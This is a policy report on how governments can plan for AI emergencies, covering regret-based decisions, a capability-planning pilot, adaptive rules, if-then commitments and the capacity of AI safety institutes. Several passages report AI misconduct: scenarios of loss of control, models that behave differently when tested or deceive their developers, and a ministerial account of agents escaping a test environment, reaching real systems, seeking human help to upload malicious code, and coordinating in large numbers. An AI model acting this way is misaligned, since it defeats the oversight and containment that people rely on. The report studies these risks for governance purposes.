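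The statistician Leonard Savage, whose work is the source of the regret formula, knew about this weakness. Lempert and colleagues list several problems he described, including clearly unreasonable results, which arise because the rule is too sensitive to unlikely events with very large consequences. In a group, the rule also gives a view the same weight whether one person holds it or a hundred do.

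Mogensen and Thorstad raise the less obvious problem that an option's regret depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose an official proposes a crash programme that costs 12 in the slow future, 10 in the continuing one and 1 in a take-off. A government using minimax regret would reject it, because its largest regret is 12. But adding it to the list lowers the best possible cost in a take-off from 6 to 1, which raises the largest regret of core capacity to 9. The largest regret of the full programme is still 7, so under minimax regret the government should now switch from core capacity to the full programme, even though the only change is the addition of an option it rejected.

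They recommend a fixed standard instead, particularly where the danger is a catastrophe. A fixed limit on cost does not change when someone adds an option. It also deals better with futures in which every option is terrible, because the least bad option has zero regret even if millions of people might die. Safety Valve's worst case was close to this, since even the best strategy there gave a dismal result. Someone who looked only at regret could miss the need for a new option.

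These are good reasons not to apply minimax regret mechanically, and Lempert and colleagues did not. They used regret to find the futures in which a strategy fails, then left people to judge whether those futures were likely enough to matter. The government in the example could do the same. If core capacity costs 14 in a take-off, the full programme has the lower expected cost only when the chance of a take-off is above about 30%. Ministers who think the chance is much lower can reject the minimax-regret choice and explain why.

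Planners can also use probabilities where they have good ones. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a climate study, averages over uncertain numbers within each economic model, but uses minimax regret to choose between policies when the models differ. An AI planner might similarly use past data to estimate how often government computers fail, and use minimax regret only for the pace of AI progress.

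### Capability-based planning for AI emergencies

Real governments have far more than three options, and nobody can credibly price most of them in a future with very advanced AI. Mengesha and colleagues therefore avoid prices and use capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security in which planners ask what they would need to be able to do across many possible emergencies. In their August 2026 pilot study, they collected varied scenarios, rated response capabilities against each one, and then applied a decision rule to the ratings.

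The scenarios cover four types of crisis that researchers consider especially serious. For each type, the team chose three features in advance, gave each two possible values, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

| Type of crisis | Features that vary between scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI | Few or many actors have the AI; harm is tangible or intangible; AI has or has not repeatedly improved itself |
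| Concentration of power | Somebody intends the outcome or nobody does; the user has authority or lacks it; a person approves the key action or AI takes it alone |
| AI and biological threats | Intended or not; with authority or without; few or many actors |
| AI and cyber attacks | Intended or not; few or many actors; a person approves the key action or AI takes it alone |

Four types with eight combinations each would make 32 scenarios, but the library has 28 according to one passage of the study and 29 according to another. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the more severe ones. The team wanted variety, so it did not require scenarios to be likely.

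The team defined each response capability as an action applied to a target. For example, combining the action "contain" with the target "deployment" gives the capability to contain an AI system that is already in use. The team drew its list of 65 capabilities from earlier work on AI governance and incident response.

For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the study calls gates:

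- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a generally competent government put it together in time, without having prepared for it?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because no realistic substitute exists?

The rater then gives two scores from 1 to 3. The effectiveness score ranges from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. The side-effects score ranges from taking only government money and effort to causing severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger. Keeping the scores separate matters because some powerful measures, such as cutting off a large data centre, could stop a crisis and also do great damage.

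The timing of a response can change its rating, so the raters divide each scenario into moments. Starting with the earliest, they ask whether the need has arisen, whether a well-meaning government would know that it should act, and whether its action would reach the target. They rate the capability at the first moment when all three answers are yes. This prevents high scores for a shutdown order that the government could have issued only before anyone knew there was a problem.

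Governments with different priorities can use the finished ratings. The pilot compared five decision rules and scored each capability by the share of scenarios in which it met a given rule.

| Decision rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
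| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | As for load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten humanity's existence |

The load-bearing rule selects capabilities that a government could not replace with something else. Mengesha and colleagues also call this rule "minimax", but it is unrelated to minimax regret.

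### What the pilot found

Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. If that result holds up, a government could begin with these forms of coordination before deciding how much risk to accept.

The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions met the standard in only 4% of scenarios (one of 28), while containing a deployed AI system met it in 32% (nine), more than any other capability. This is plausible, because mobilising institutions helps in almost any emergency but rarely ends one. With so few scenarios, a few changed ratings could alter the order.

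The number of indispensable capabilities also varied by type of crisis. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated were indispensable, whereas biological scenarios needed few. None was indispensable in a scenario about winning a race to AGI. The team suggests that its list may lack something important, or that an emergency response is the wrong way to handle that problem.

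If a response needs 12 capabilities at once, a government with 11 may be little better off than one with none. In the worked example, the moderate option, core capacity, was attractive because it halved the losses from a take-off. If a partial set of capabilities achieved nothing in a take-off, core capacity would leave the government worse off in that future than waiting would, and minimax regret would favour the full programme.

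According to the ratings, governments would usually need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could put together in time was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber attacks. Health agencies and cyber security teams already exist, which probably explains much of the difference.

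Four of the 13 capabilities were needed only in scenarios that threatened humanity's existence: containment of computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. A government that wanted to insure against the most extreme outcomes could start with these four.

Mengesha and colleagues treat their ranking as tentative, and they are right to. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and made the ratings themselves instead of consulting a large panel of experts. No state has ever had to use many of these capabilities, so an effectiveness rating is often an informed guess. The ratings also assume that the government is generally competent, which is not always true. Completing the work would take thousands of judgements, because 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios make 1,820 pairs, and several people should rate each pair. The team tried using language models as raters,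 but says that someone would have to check the models against human experts before relying on them.

The agreement between the rules is also less impressive than it looks, because the rules overlap. Any capability that counts under decisive-only or do-no-harm in a given scenario must also count under no-regret, and any that counts under the worst-case rule must also count as load-bearing. All five rules require a capability to be at least partly effective, so some agreement was to be expected. The pilot is good evidence that a small team can carry out the method, but its results are only weak evidence about what a government should buy.

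### The choice of scenarios as a hidden weighting

If a government chooses what to prepare by counting the scenarios in which each measure would help, the result depends on which scenarios it lists. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once derived a national list of response capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. That selection favoured capabilities that would help against terrorism, without planners having to say that terrorism was the most likely danger.

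The worked example shows how large this effect can be. With one scenario for each future, core capacity has the lowest average cost, at 5, compared with 6 for the full programme and 8 for waiting. If a planner adds three more take-off scenarios with the same costs, the averages become 7.5 for core capacity, 6 for the full programme and 14 for waiting. The full programme now looks best, although the planner has no new evidence about AI. Repeating a scenario does not affect minimax regret, since four identical scenarios have the same largest regret as one, but a single extreme scenario can still decide the result. Planners who use either method should expect arguments about which scenarios to include.

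Mengesha and colleagues chose the features in advance, which makes the bias easier to see but, as they acknowledge, does not remove it. Repeated self-improvement by AI is one of the yes-or-no features for loss of control, so the design calls for it in half of those scenarios, whatever its real probability. The preference for severe scenarios adds to this bias. When the team compared its library with the five British scenarios for 2030, every crisis could occur in at least two of them, but the library overall fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

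Mogensen and Thorstad see a more basic problem. Saying that a plan does well in "more" futures requires counting or measuring the futures, and giving each one the same weight looks very much like giving each one the same probability. Yet the method's supporters adopted it because they thought nobody could justify such probabilities. The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change, concludes instead that policymakers should make their best estimates of the probabilities and use them.

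The objection shows that an unweighted count is not neutral. It does less damage to the method, because planners can vary the weights and see whether the ranking changes. They could count the extreme scenarios at half weight, then at double weight, and publish both rankings. If coordination stays near the top in both, its place does not depend on how seriously people take the extreme scenarios. If containment moves from tenth place to first, ministers will know that funding it involves a judgement about how likely those scenarios are.

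### What "no-regrets" actions cost

Officials like to call preparations "no-regrets" actions, meaning that they would be worth having whatever happens. Strictly, a no-regrets action would have zero regret in every future. Few actions meet that standard, and none of the options in the worked example does. Core capacity costs 2 in the slow future, where waiting costs nothing, so "low-regret" would be a more honest description.

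The pilot's no-regret rule is looser still. It allows side effects up to "significant", the middle of the study's scale, so a capability can count as no-regret and still harm people outside government. The rule also ignores price. Even the lowest score for side effects means only that the government alone bears the cost in money and effort, whether that is £1 million or £1 billion. The capabilities on a no-regret list could easily cost more than the budget of the department that receives it.

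Price matters most when two preparations are about equally useful. If one capability would help in 80% of scenarios and cost £500 million, and another would help in 60% and cost £5 million, the first would get the higher rating, but most finance ministries would sensibly begin with the second. Spending on AI emergencies also takes people away from other work, and engineers who can test a frontier model are hard to replace.

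Some useful steps are cheap. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments choose a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance, and check that they have working relationships with AI developers, suppliers and regulators in allied countries. They cite research from Chatham House, a British policy institute, which found that governments had built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyber attack and COVID-19, though it would have been better to have them beforehand. Officials would need time for meetings and exercises, but this would cost much less than an unprepared response.

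Containment is a harder case. A government that wanted to be able to cut off computing power quickly might need new laws, technical staff on call and agreements with cloud companies, some of them abroad. Before paying for this, ministers could reasonably ask how likely an emergency would have to be to justify the expense, as RAND did with Safety Valve. The pilot cannot be used to work this out because it includes no prices. By design, it also leaves open when a government should start investing in capabilities it may never need.

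## How can plans and rules be built to change as AI changes?

A government that is reluctant to pay now for powers it may never need can decide in advance what evidence would persuade it to start. This is the idea behind adaptive governance, in which officials write rules and build institutions that they expect to monitor and revise as evidence arrives. Someone has to monitor the evidence, someone needs the authority to decide when to act on it, and everyone has to know what will happen then. The table gives an example of each main tool.

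| Tool | Who watches | What they measure | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive pathways (Dutch water plans) | A group of expert institutes | Eight indicators of change | Ministers and parliament | A switch to the next measure |
| Planned adaptation (US air quality) | The regulator and its scientific advisers | New research on health | The regulator | A limit stays or changes |
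| Sunset clause (US terrorism insurance) | Congress | Whether the law is still worth its cost | Congress | The law expires unless renewed |
| Regulatory sandbox (EU AI Act) | A national authority | How a product performs in a supervised trial | The same authority | A report, or an end to the trial |
| Delegated rule-making (EU AI Act) | The European Commission and outside scientists | Computing power used in training, and other signs of ability | The Commission, subject to a veto | A new threshold |
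| If-then commitment (AI companies) | The developer's testers, sometimes with outsiders | Dangerous abilities | The developer | Stronger safeguards or a delay |

### Adaptive pathways

The sea around the Netherlands could rise by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the country cannot rebuild its dikes whenever a forecast changes. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposes a way to plan without choosing one forecast. Its central concept is the tipping point, the condition under which a measure no longer meets the plan's goals. A measure reaches that point, its "sell-by date", sooner in some scenarios than in others.

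Planners begin by defining success in measurable terms. In the Dutch example, success meant no floods and no more than one water shortage a decade for the next 100 years, without harm to nature. They then work out where the present policy would fall short in each scenario, list measures that could close the gap, and estimate a sell-by date for each one. Next they link the measures into pathways, so that another takes over when one expires, and draw the result like a metro map, with stations where the government can switch pathways. After choosing a few preferred pathways, they set signposts, which are indicators to watch over time, and triggers, which are the values at which an agreed action starts. The plan separates what the government must do now from what it can leave until later.

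Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake that stores much of the country's fresh water. They relied on expert judgement and earlier modelling, and simplified the problem a good deal.

| Measure | Estimated sell-by date | Relative cost (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the lake's level more flexibly under the current plan | 2030–2040 | 0 |
| Raise the lake by 0.1 m with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | 0 |
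| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 | 1 |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | 1 |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 m in spring | After 2100 | 2 |

The government would not need to raise the lake's water level substantially before about 2080, but building in the wrong places could make it impossible to do so. The example plan therefore starts with cheap measures and uses planning rules to keep the expensive option of raising the lake available. People who favoured state engineering, nature or free markets preferred different routes, but all could accept more efficient water use as a first step.

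A ministry could plan its controls on AI in the same way. Suppose it requires an official to check every decision an AI system makes about a benefit claim. The rule works while the system handles a hundred claims a day. It stops working when there are more claims than officials can check, or when the system's reasoning becomes too complicated for them to follow. The ministry could choose a replacement now, perhaps random audits by a separate team, and set the backlog or error rate at which it would switch.

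### What happened to the Dutch and British water plans

The Dutch government adopted a version of this approach in its Delta Programme. According to the programme's *Adaptive delta management*, a Signal Group of experts from six institutes has looked for relevant changes since 2017 and reports every year, and officials re-examine the whole strategy every six years. In 2019, after the group reported that sea level rise might be accelerating, the minister started a research programme. The second six-year review reached the minister on 7 September 2026. Its main conclusion, according to the water board HHNK's *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, was that the Netherlands must adapt to climate change faster. Co Verdaas, the Delta Commissioner who presented the review, ruled out simply continuing on the current course.

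Carrying out the plan has been harder than reviewing it. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Concerns about freshwater* (2026) shows that the first phase of freshwater measures cost €513 million, 40% more than the budget of €365 million, although the minister had regarded the measures as easy. A decree on the IJsselmeer's water level came five years late. A project to continuously measure the flow in one branch of the Rhine was delayed by four years, so the planners had to work without those measurements.

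Britain's plan for tidal flooding in London offers clearer evidence that a scheduled review can change decisions. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the first full review brought forward the deadline for improving defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The review also moved the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. The deadline for having the chosen solution working remained 2070, but the agency concluded that it had to decide earlier because planning and approval would take longer than it had allowed.

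*Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* (Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues, 2017) describes how vague goals hampered planners, a problem that AI planners are likely to share. Dutch officials had to suspend work on tipping points for fresh water because the policy did not say precisely enough what counted as failure. The definition can change how long a plan is expected to last. Haasnoot and colleagues first estimated that the current plan would last about 30 years, but later modelling showed that this estimate allowed only one shortage a century. With one shortage allowed per decade, the plan would last about 50 years.

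The other difficulty is that noise can hide a trend. River flow varies so much from year to year that even rapid climate change might take three or four decades to show up reliably in the measurements. Pathways work best for something that changes steadily, such as sea level. The time horizon of AI systems has also risen fairly steadily, but Mengesha and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may appear abruptly.

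Flexibility also makes it harder for the people affected to plan. Dutch farmers may hesitate to expand while the government has not decided whether to store more water. Bloemen and colleagues point out that this uncertainty can usefully discourage farmers from depending on water that may not come, but can also delay investment that everyone wants. They cite British research in which a crude rule, adding 20% to expected peak river flows, changed local flood plans more than sea-level guidance that scientists kept updating. The changing guidance had made officials more anxious about what to do.

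The evidence for pathways is encouraging but thin. Several people who had helped to run the two plans co-wrote the Bloemen study. In a 2013 survey at a Dutch delta conference, 72% of the 645 respondents thought the programme linked short-term decisions to long-term aims, but only 47% judged the use of pathways positively. *The practice of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands* (de Jong, de Vries and Timmermans, 2021) examined how local bodies applied the approach and noted that little was known about how it worked in practice. Researchers also cannot observe how the Netherlands would have fared under an ordinary plan.

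### Planned adaptation and scheduled reviews

Planned adaptation is a simpler tool, in which a regulator commits to revisiting a rule and to gathering the knowledge it will need to do so. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) is an initial survey of the practice in American environmental, health and safety rules. By 2016 there was enough interest for an international conference, and the IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) records sessions on driverless cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

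Air pollution limits are a good test of scheduled reviews because the US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main limits every five years, with advice from independent scientists. The agency set the annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, kept it there in 2006, cut it to 12 in 2012, kept it again in 2020, and cut it to 9 in 2024. The reviews led to two cuts, but the decisions came four to nine years apart instead of every five.

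GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) covers more than 1,300 reviews of existing rules that selected US federal agencies completed between 2001 and 2006. It found that the reviews agencies were required to do most often led to no change, while those they chose to do led to action more often. A 2014 follow-up, also titled *Reexamining Regulations*, reported that almost all the completed analyses it examined had led to changes in rules or other action.

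Compulsory reviews may be useful even when they lead to no change, because they also cover rules that work. When agencies choose what to review, they tend to pick rules they already suspect are faulty. But some agencies have avoided compulsory reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* describes a law that requires agencies to re-examine rules with a significant effect on small businesses and other small organisations. Agencies had wide discretion over which rules qualified, and some avoided reviewing theirs by arguing that the effect came from the underlying statute, not the rule. A duty to review AI rules would therefore need to specify which rules must be reviewed and when.

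### Sunset clauses

If a review never happens, the old rule normally stays in force, but a law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress put a sunset clause in the terrorism insurance law that RAND studied, so members had to debate the law's cost again in 2007.

An expiry date, or sunset clause, forces legislators to decide whether to renew a law, but it doesn't ensure that they consider the decision carefully. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 gave ministers temporary powers for two years, with a vote in the House of Commons every six months, and MPs kept the powers at every vote. Even so, a sunset clause would suit an emergency power to shut down AI systems, since the danger is that ministers keep the power after the need has passed. It would be less suitable for a law requiring companies to test their models, because a divided legislature could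 let the requirement lapse just as the models became more dangerous, without anyone having argued that testing was unnecessary.

### Sandboxes and delegated powers in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, was written for a technology that its drafters knew would change. It provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a national authority supervises a company for a limited time, under an agreed plan, as the company develops or tests an AI system. The authority can stop the trial if nobody can reduce a serious risk, and writes a report at the end. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act.

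Regulators can learn a lot from a sandbox about a particular product, such as a tool that sorts hospital patients by urgency, but they will learn less about a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. Sandboxes are also voluntary, so companies with something to hide are unlikely to apply.

The Act's delegated powers matter more for frontier AI. A legislature that delegates rule-making fixes the aim of a law and lets the executive adjust the technical details. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It then has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold is a trigger because these duties follow without any further political decision.

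But training compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Xavier notes that many recent gains came from further training after the main run and from giving models more computing power when they answer, so a rule based only on training compute will miss some capable systems. Under the Act, independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model below the threshold, and the Commission can then designate it if it is as capable as those above. The Commission can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Act requires it to make such changes "when necessary" but sets no date.

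Elsewhere the Act does set a schedule, requiring the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The Commission can add a high-risk use through its delegated powers, but banning another practice requires new legislation, which could take years.

### If-then commitments

AI companies have developed their own kind of trigger, the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to devise it in 2023, describes it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) as a promise to take a stated measure if a stated AI capability or event is observed. Usually the developer promises to have certain protections ready once a model has a dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they are not ready.

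Karnofsky's main example of an if-then commitment concerns a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The commitment applies if the model would give a malicious person with some money but no expertise a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer must then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent users from getting such help, and must store its weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

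People can agree on the promise without agreeing on a forecast, which is part of its appeal. Someone who thinks such a model will arrive next year can expect protections soon, while a sceptic can expect the company to pay for some tests and little else. The promise also gives engineers a deadline, and Anthropic said that several of its teams had to hire quickly to be ready in time.

If-then commitments work for dangers that can be prevented and have a recognisable threshold. The Carnegie Endowment paper advises against relying on them for harms that build up through many small incidents, which would include much of what Britain classes as chronic risk.

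Karnofsky thought regulators might be able to put tested commitments into law after about two years. California has partly done this. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, including the thresholds they use, and to review them every year. Each company still chooses its own thresholds. A company that makes a significant change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. From 2027, a state department will also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

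Governments could make if-then commitments too. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a state would first have to decide which body responds, what legal powers it has, and where its money and experts will come from. Otherwise the condition might be met when nobody is ready to carry out the promised response.

### Xavier's framework for public bodies

Public bodies that use AI also need to know when to change their own rules. Xavier proposes a framework for ministries, courts and regulators that should work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. It has six layers:

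- capability intelligence, in which staff track what AI systems can do and how reliably they do it;
- risk tiering, which sorts each use by type of risk, by how sensitive the field is and by whether anyone could reverse a mistake;
- conditional controls, which tighten access, add human review or suspend a system when a trigger is reached;
- defence in depth, which combines several safeguards because any one of them may fail;
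- sociotechnical implementation, which means redesigning jobs, training and responsibilities along with the software;
- a learning and revision cycle, with reviews every three or six months that cover incidents, near misses and updates to models.

The second layer is particularly useful because a tax office can correct a wrong letter more easily than a court can undo a year of wrongful imprisonment. The third layer is the least finished. Xavier wants the controls to activate automatically but gives no trigger values, so each institution would have to choose its own.

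Xavier also acknowledges that the framework has not been tested empirically. It combines ideas from the International AI Safety Report, the OECD and research on digital government. Many of these ideas are sensible, but no evidence shows that a ministry using all six layers would make fewer mistakes. A fair test would give the framework to some agencies and not others, then compare how quickly the two groups noticed and corrected problems.

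### How early must a trigger come?

Planners can calculate roughly where to put a trigger if they know how long the response takes. Haasnoot and colleagues note that most measures cannot start working on their sell-by date and need a lead time. For something that grows exponentially, the lead time has a large effect. If an action takes *L* months and the measure doubles every *d* months, the measure will grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) before the action is complete. To be ready in time, the government must start at

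trigger = danger level / 2^(*L*/*d*).

Suppose a government decided that AI would become dangerous at a time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of a skilled person's work. No government has adopted this figure. The table shows the time horizon at which the government would have to start preparing, using the old doubling time of seven months and the recent one of 3.6 months.

| Time needed to act | Trigger if horizons double every 7 months | Trigger if they double every 3.6 months |
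|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 137 hours | 114 hours |
| 12 months | 51 hours | 17 hours |
| 18 months | 28 hours | 5 hours |

If an action takes a year and has to be finished by the time models reach 167 hours, the trigger for starting it is about 51 hours at the old pace of doubling every seven months, and about 17 hours at the new pace of doubling every 3.6 months. In November 2026 METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. A government that trusted the seven-month figure would therefore think it could wait, while one that trusted the 3.6-month figure would find that it should already have begun. At the faster pace, models would go from 27 hours to 167 in about nine and a half months, which is less time than the action takes.

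The time it takes to notice that a trigger has been reached also counts towards *L*. An agency that reviews the evidence twice a year could notice nearly six months late, which would raise *L* from 12 months to about 18 and lower the safe trigger from 17 hours to 5. The government would also lose more than four months at the faster pace if METR's estimate of the horizon were too low by a factor of 2.3, which is possible according to ErnestScribbler's analysis.

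The first row of the table suggests that shortening the response would reduce the problem more than improving the forecast would. If ministers pass the necessary law, sign the contracts and train the staff beforehand, so that only two months of work remain, the two triggers are 137 and 114 hours. People who disagree about the pace of AI would then have little reason to disagree about which trigger to use.

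Early triggers do cause false alarms. If progress stopped at a horizon of 60 hours, a government that had acted at 17 hours would have paid for protection it did not need. It could waste less by tying cheap steps, such as drafting legislation, to the early trigger and expensive ones to a later trigger. The calculation also assumes steady exponential growth, so the government would get too little warning if growth sped up.

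### Disputed thresholds and unreliable tests

A formula cannot settle whether a model has reached a threshold. According to Mengesha and colleagues, disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether it has been crossed, has blocked joint action in climate negotiations and could do the same for AI. They add that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm that one has been crossed.

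It is hard to test directly whether an AI model has a dangerous ability. To find out whether a model can help novices build and release a weapon, the ideal experiment would ask them to do it, which nobody could allow. Researchers can instead have volunteers perform similar laboratory tasks with harmless materials, but this is slow and expensive. As of 2024, developers mostly gave models sets of questions that were easier than the real task. A model that fails such a test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore recommends a buffer, so that protections start when tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near.

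Tests can make a model seem less dangerous than it is if the testers do not know how to bring out its full abilities, or more dangerous than it is if it has memorised the answers. Underestimating the danger is more likely when a model can distinguish a test from real use.

Some results will be ambiguous, so a good trigger has to specify what happens when nobody is sure. In that case, the developer can carry on if the rule requires proof that a model is dangerous, but must add protections or wait if the rule requires proof that it is safe. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous ability completely, so requiring proof of safety could hold back useful models indefinitely unless the rule also defined how much evidence is enough. Agreeing on this in advance might matter more than the exact number in the threshold.

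People also get used to things that once alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tripwires that someone might have written in 2020, such as AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done these things or come close, and that companies should therefore pause as if they had promised to. One reply is that a tripwire written in 2020 would have rested on a poor understanding of AI, and that models crossed it without a catastrophe. That may justify moving the tripwire, but the argument would be more convincing if the developer had said beforehand what evidence would justify moving it.

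### Developers who rewrite their promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company changing its own trigger for action. Under the early versions, Anthropic promised to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, no longer commits the company to pause regardless of what its rivals do. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises to publish regular reports on risk.

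The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument, and the Carnegie Endowment paper had already suggested "escape clauses" for a company whose less careful rivals are about to overtake it. The paper also described early commitments as experiments that might look ill-conceived within a year or two, so an adaptive policy has to allow for changing them.

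But the company withdrew the pause in the situation where it mattered most and would cost the company most. Mengesha and colleagues had warned that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint unless outsiders verify and enforce it. California's law now requires a large developer to explain such a change, which helps outsiders to criticise it but does not let them stop it. A government that builds its own plans around a company's pause could find that the company has withdrawn it.

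### Who shapes the reviews?

Companies can also adapt to a public rule without breaking it. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that firms learn to design products around regulatory categories, for example by splitting up or renaming a system so it falls outside them. Paz presents no data, but a fixed compute threshold clearly creates this incentive, since a developer that stays just below it avoids a good deal of work. Revising the rules regularly makes them harder to design around, because the boundary may move.

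Revision also gives interested parties another chance to weaken the rule. AI developers know more about their models than any regulator, and can afford to take part in every consultation. Established interests may prefer to prevent change. Bloemen and colleagues cite research on flood policy in which unequal power between rival coalitions held back institutional reform.

GAO reported in 2007 that agencies documented mandatory reviews more fully, but that outsiders had relatively more say in which rules received voluntary ones. Voluntary reviews also led to action more often. That may mean that outsiders knew which rules were failing, but a company could use the same influence to seek a weaker rule. An AI regulator could keep the benefit of outside input by letting anyone propose a review, provided it published who asked, what evidence they supplied and why it agreed.

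## Do public bodies have the people, access and powers that the plans assume?

A trigger works only if a public body can tell when it has been met and can then act. For frontier AI, the body usually needs staff who can test models, access to the models before release, and the legal power to make developers respond to the results. The crisis-planning pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggested that governments would need to arrange most of this before an emergency.

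Hardly anyone thinks governments have the capacity these plans assume. The more useful question is which part of that capacity is scarcest, because a government that lacks engineers needs a different remedy from one whose engineers cannot access the models.

### Three institutes with different powers

The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department's standards agency. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

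| Institution | Origin and legal basis | Access to models | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Ministers created it in 2023; it has no statutory powers | Voluntary; interrupted in September 2026 and restored in October | None |
| CAISI (US) | The Commerce Department formed it in 2025 from an earlier institute | Voluntary agreements with developers | None of its own, though the Commerce Department used export controls against two models in June 2026 |
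| AI Office (EU) | The Commission created it in 2024; its powers come from the AI Act | Can demand information and evaluate models (since August 2026) | The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market (since August 2026) |

The EU has the most explicit legal powers and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to judge them by results.

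The United States has gone furthest in practice, using a law meant for another purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. Export controls are a strange basis for licensing because they determine who may have a model, and a model can be safe for foreigners to have but dangerous at home, or the reverse.

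### People and money at the British institute

If any government has enough people to test frontier AI, it is probably Britain's. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg describes the AI Security Institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. In October 2026, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) announced £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, on top of the £240 million the institute already had.

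Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that AISI has brought top technical people into government although it pays less than private companies. This is a partial counterexample to the usual explanation that governments cannot hire AI experts because of low pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

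Other public bodies may not be able to do the same. AISI can offer engineers a chance to examine models that almost nobody outside the companies has seen, which a water regulator cannot. If this access is much of what attracts them, losing it could mean losing staff as well as information. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against spreading them too thinly, for instance by asking the institute to fund research or lead the use of AI in public services.

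Good staff have not prevented incidents at the institute, either. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), described several incidents over the summer in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended. OpenAI and Anthropic reported some of them, and AISI reported one of its own. Across the incidents, agents broke out of a test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached real computer systems, and tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days.

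Narayan stressed that all the incidents began in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. AISI had deliberately given its agent internet access. It responded as a public body should. It stopped the work, investigated and published what it found, and is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Even so, the government's own specialists could not always contain the AI systems they were running, which is a reason to doubt that it could contain other people's systems in an emergency, as it intends to.

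### Access that depends on goodwill

AISI has no legal right to see an unreleased model. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that AISI could not get some developers' models for testing, even though companies had agreed to allow this at the Bletchley Park summit. The MPs wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. Access had improved so much by May 2026 that a minister described AISI as one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief, which publishes exchanges in Parliament.

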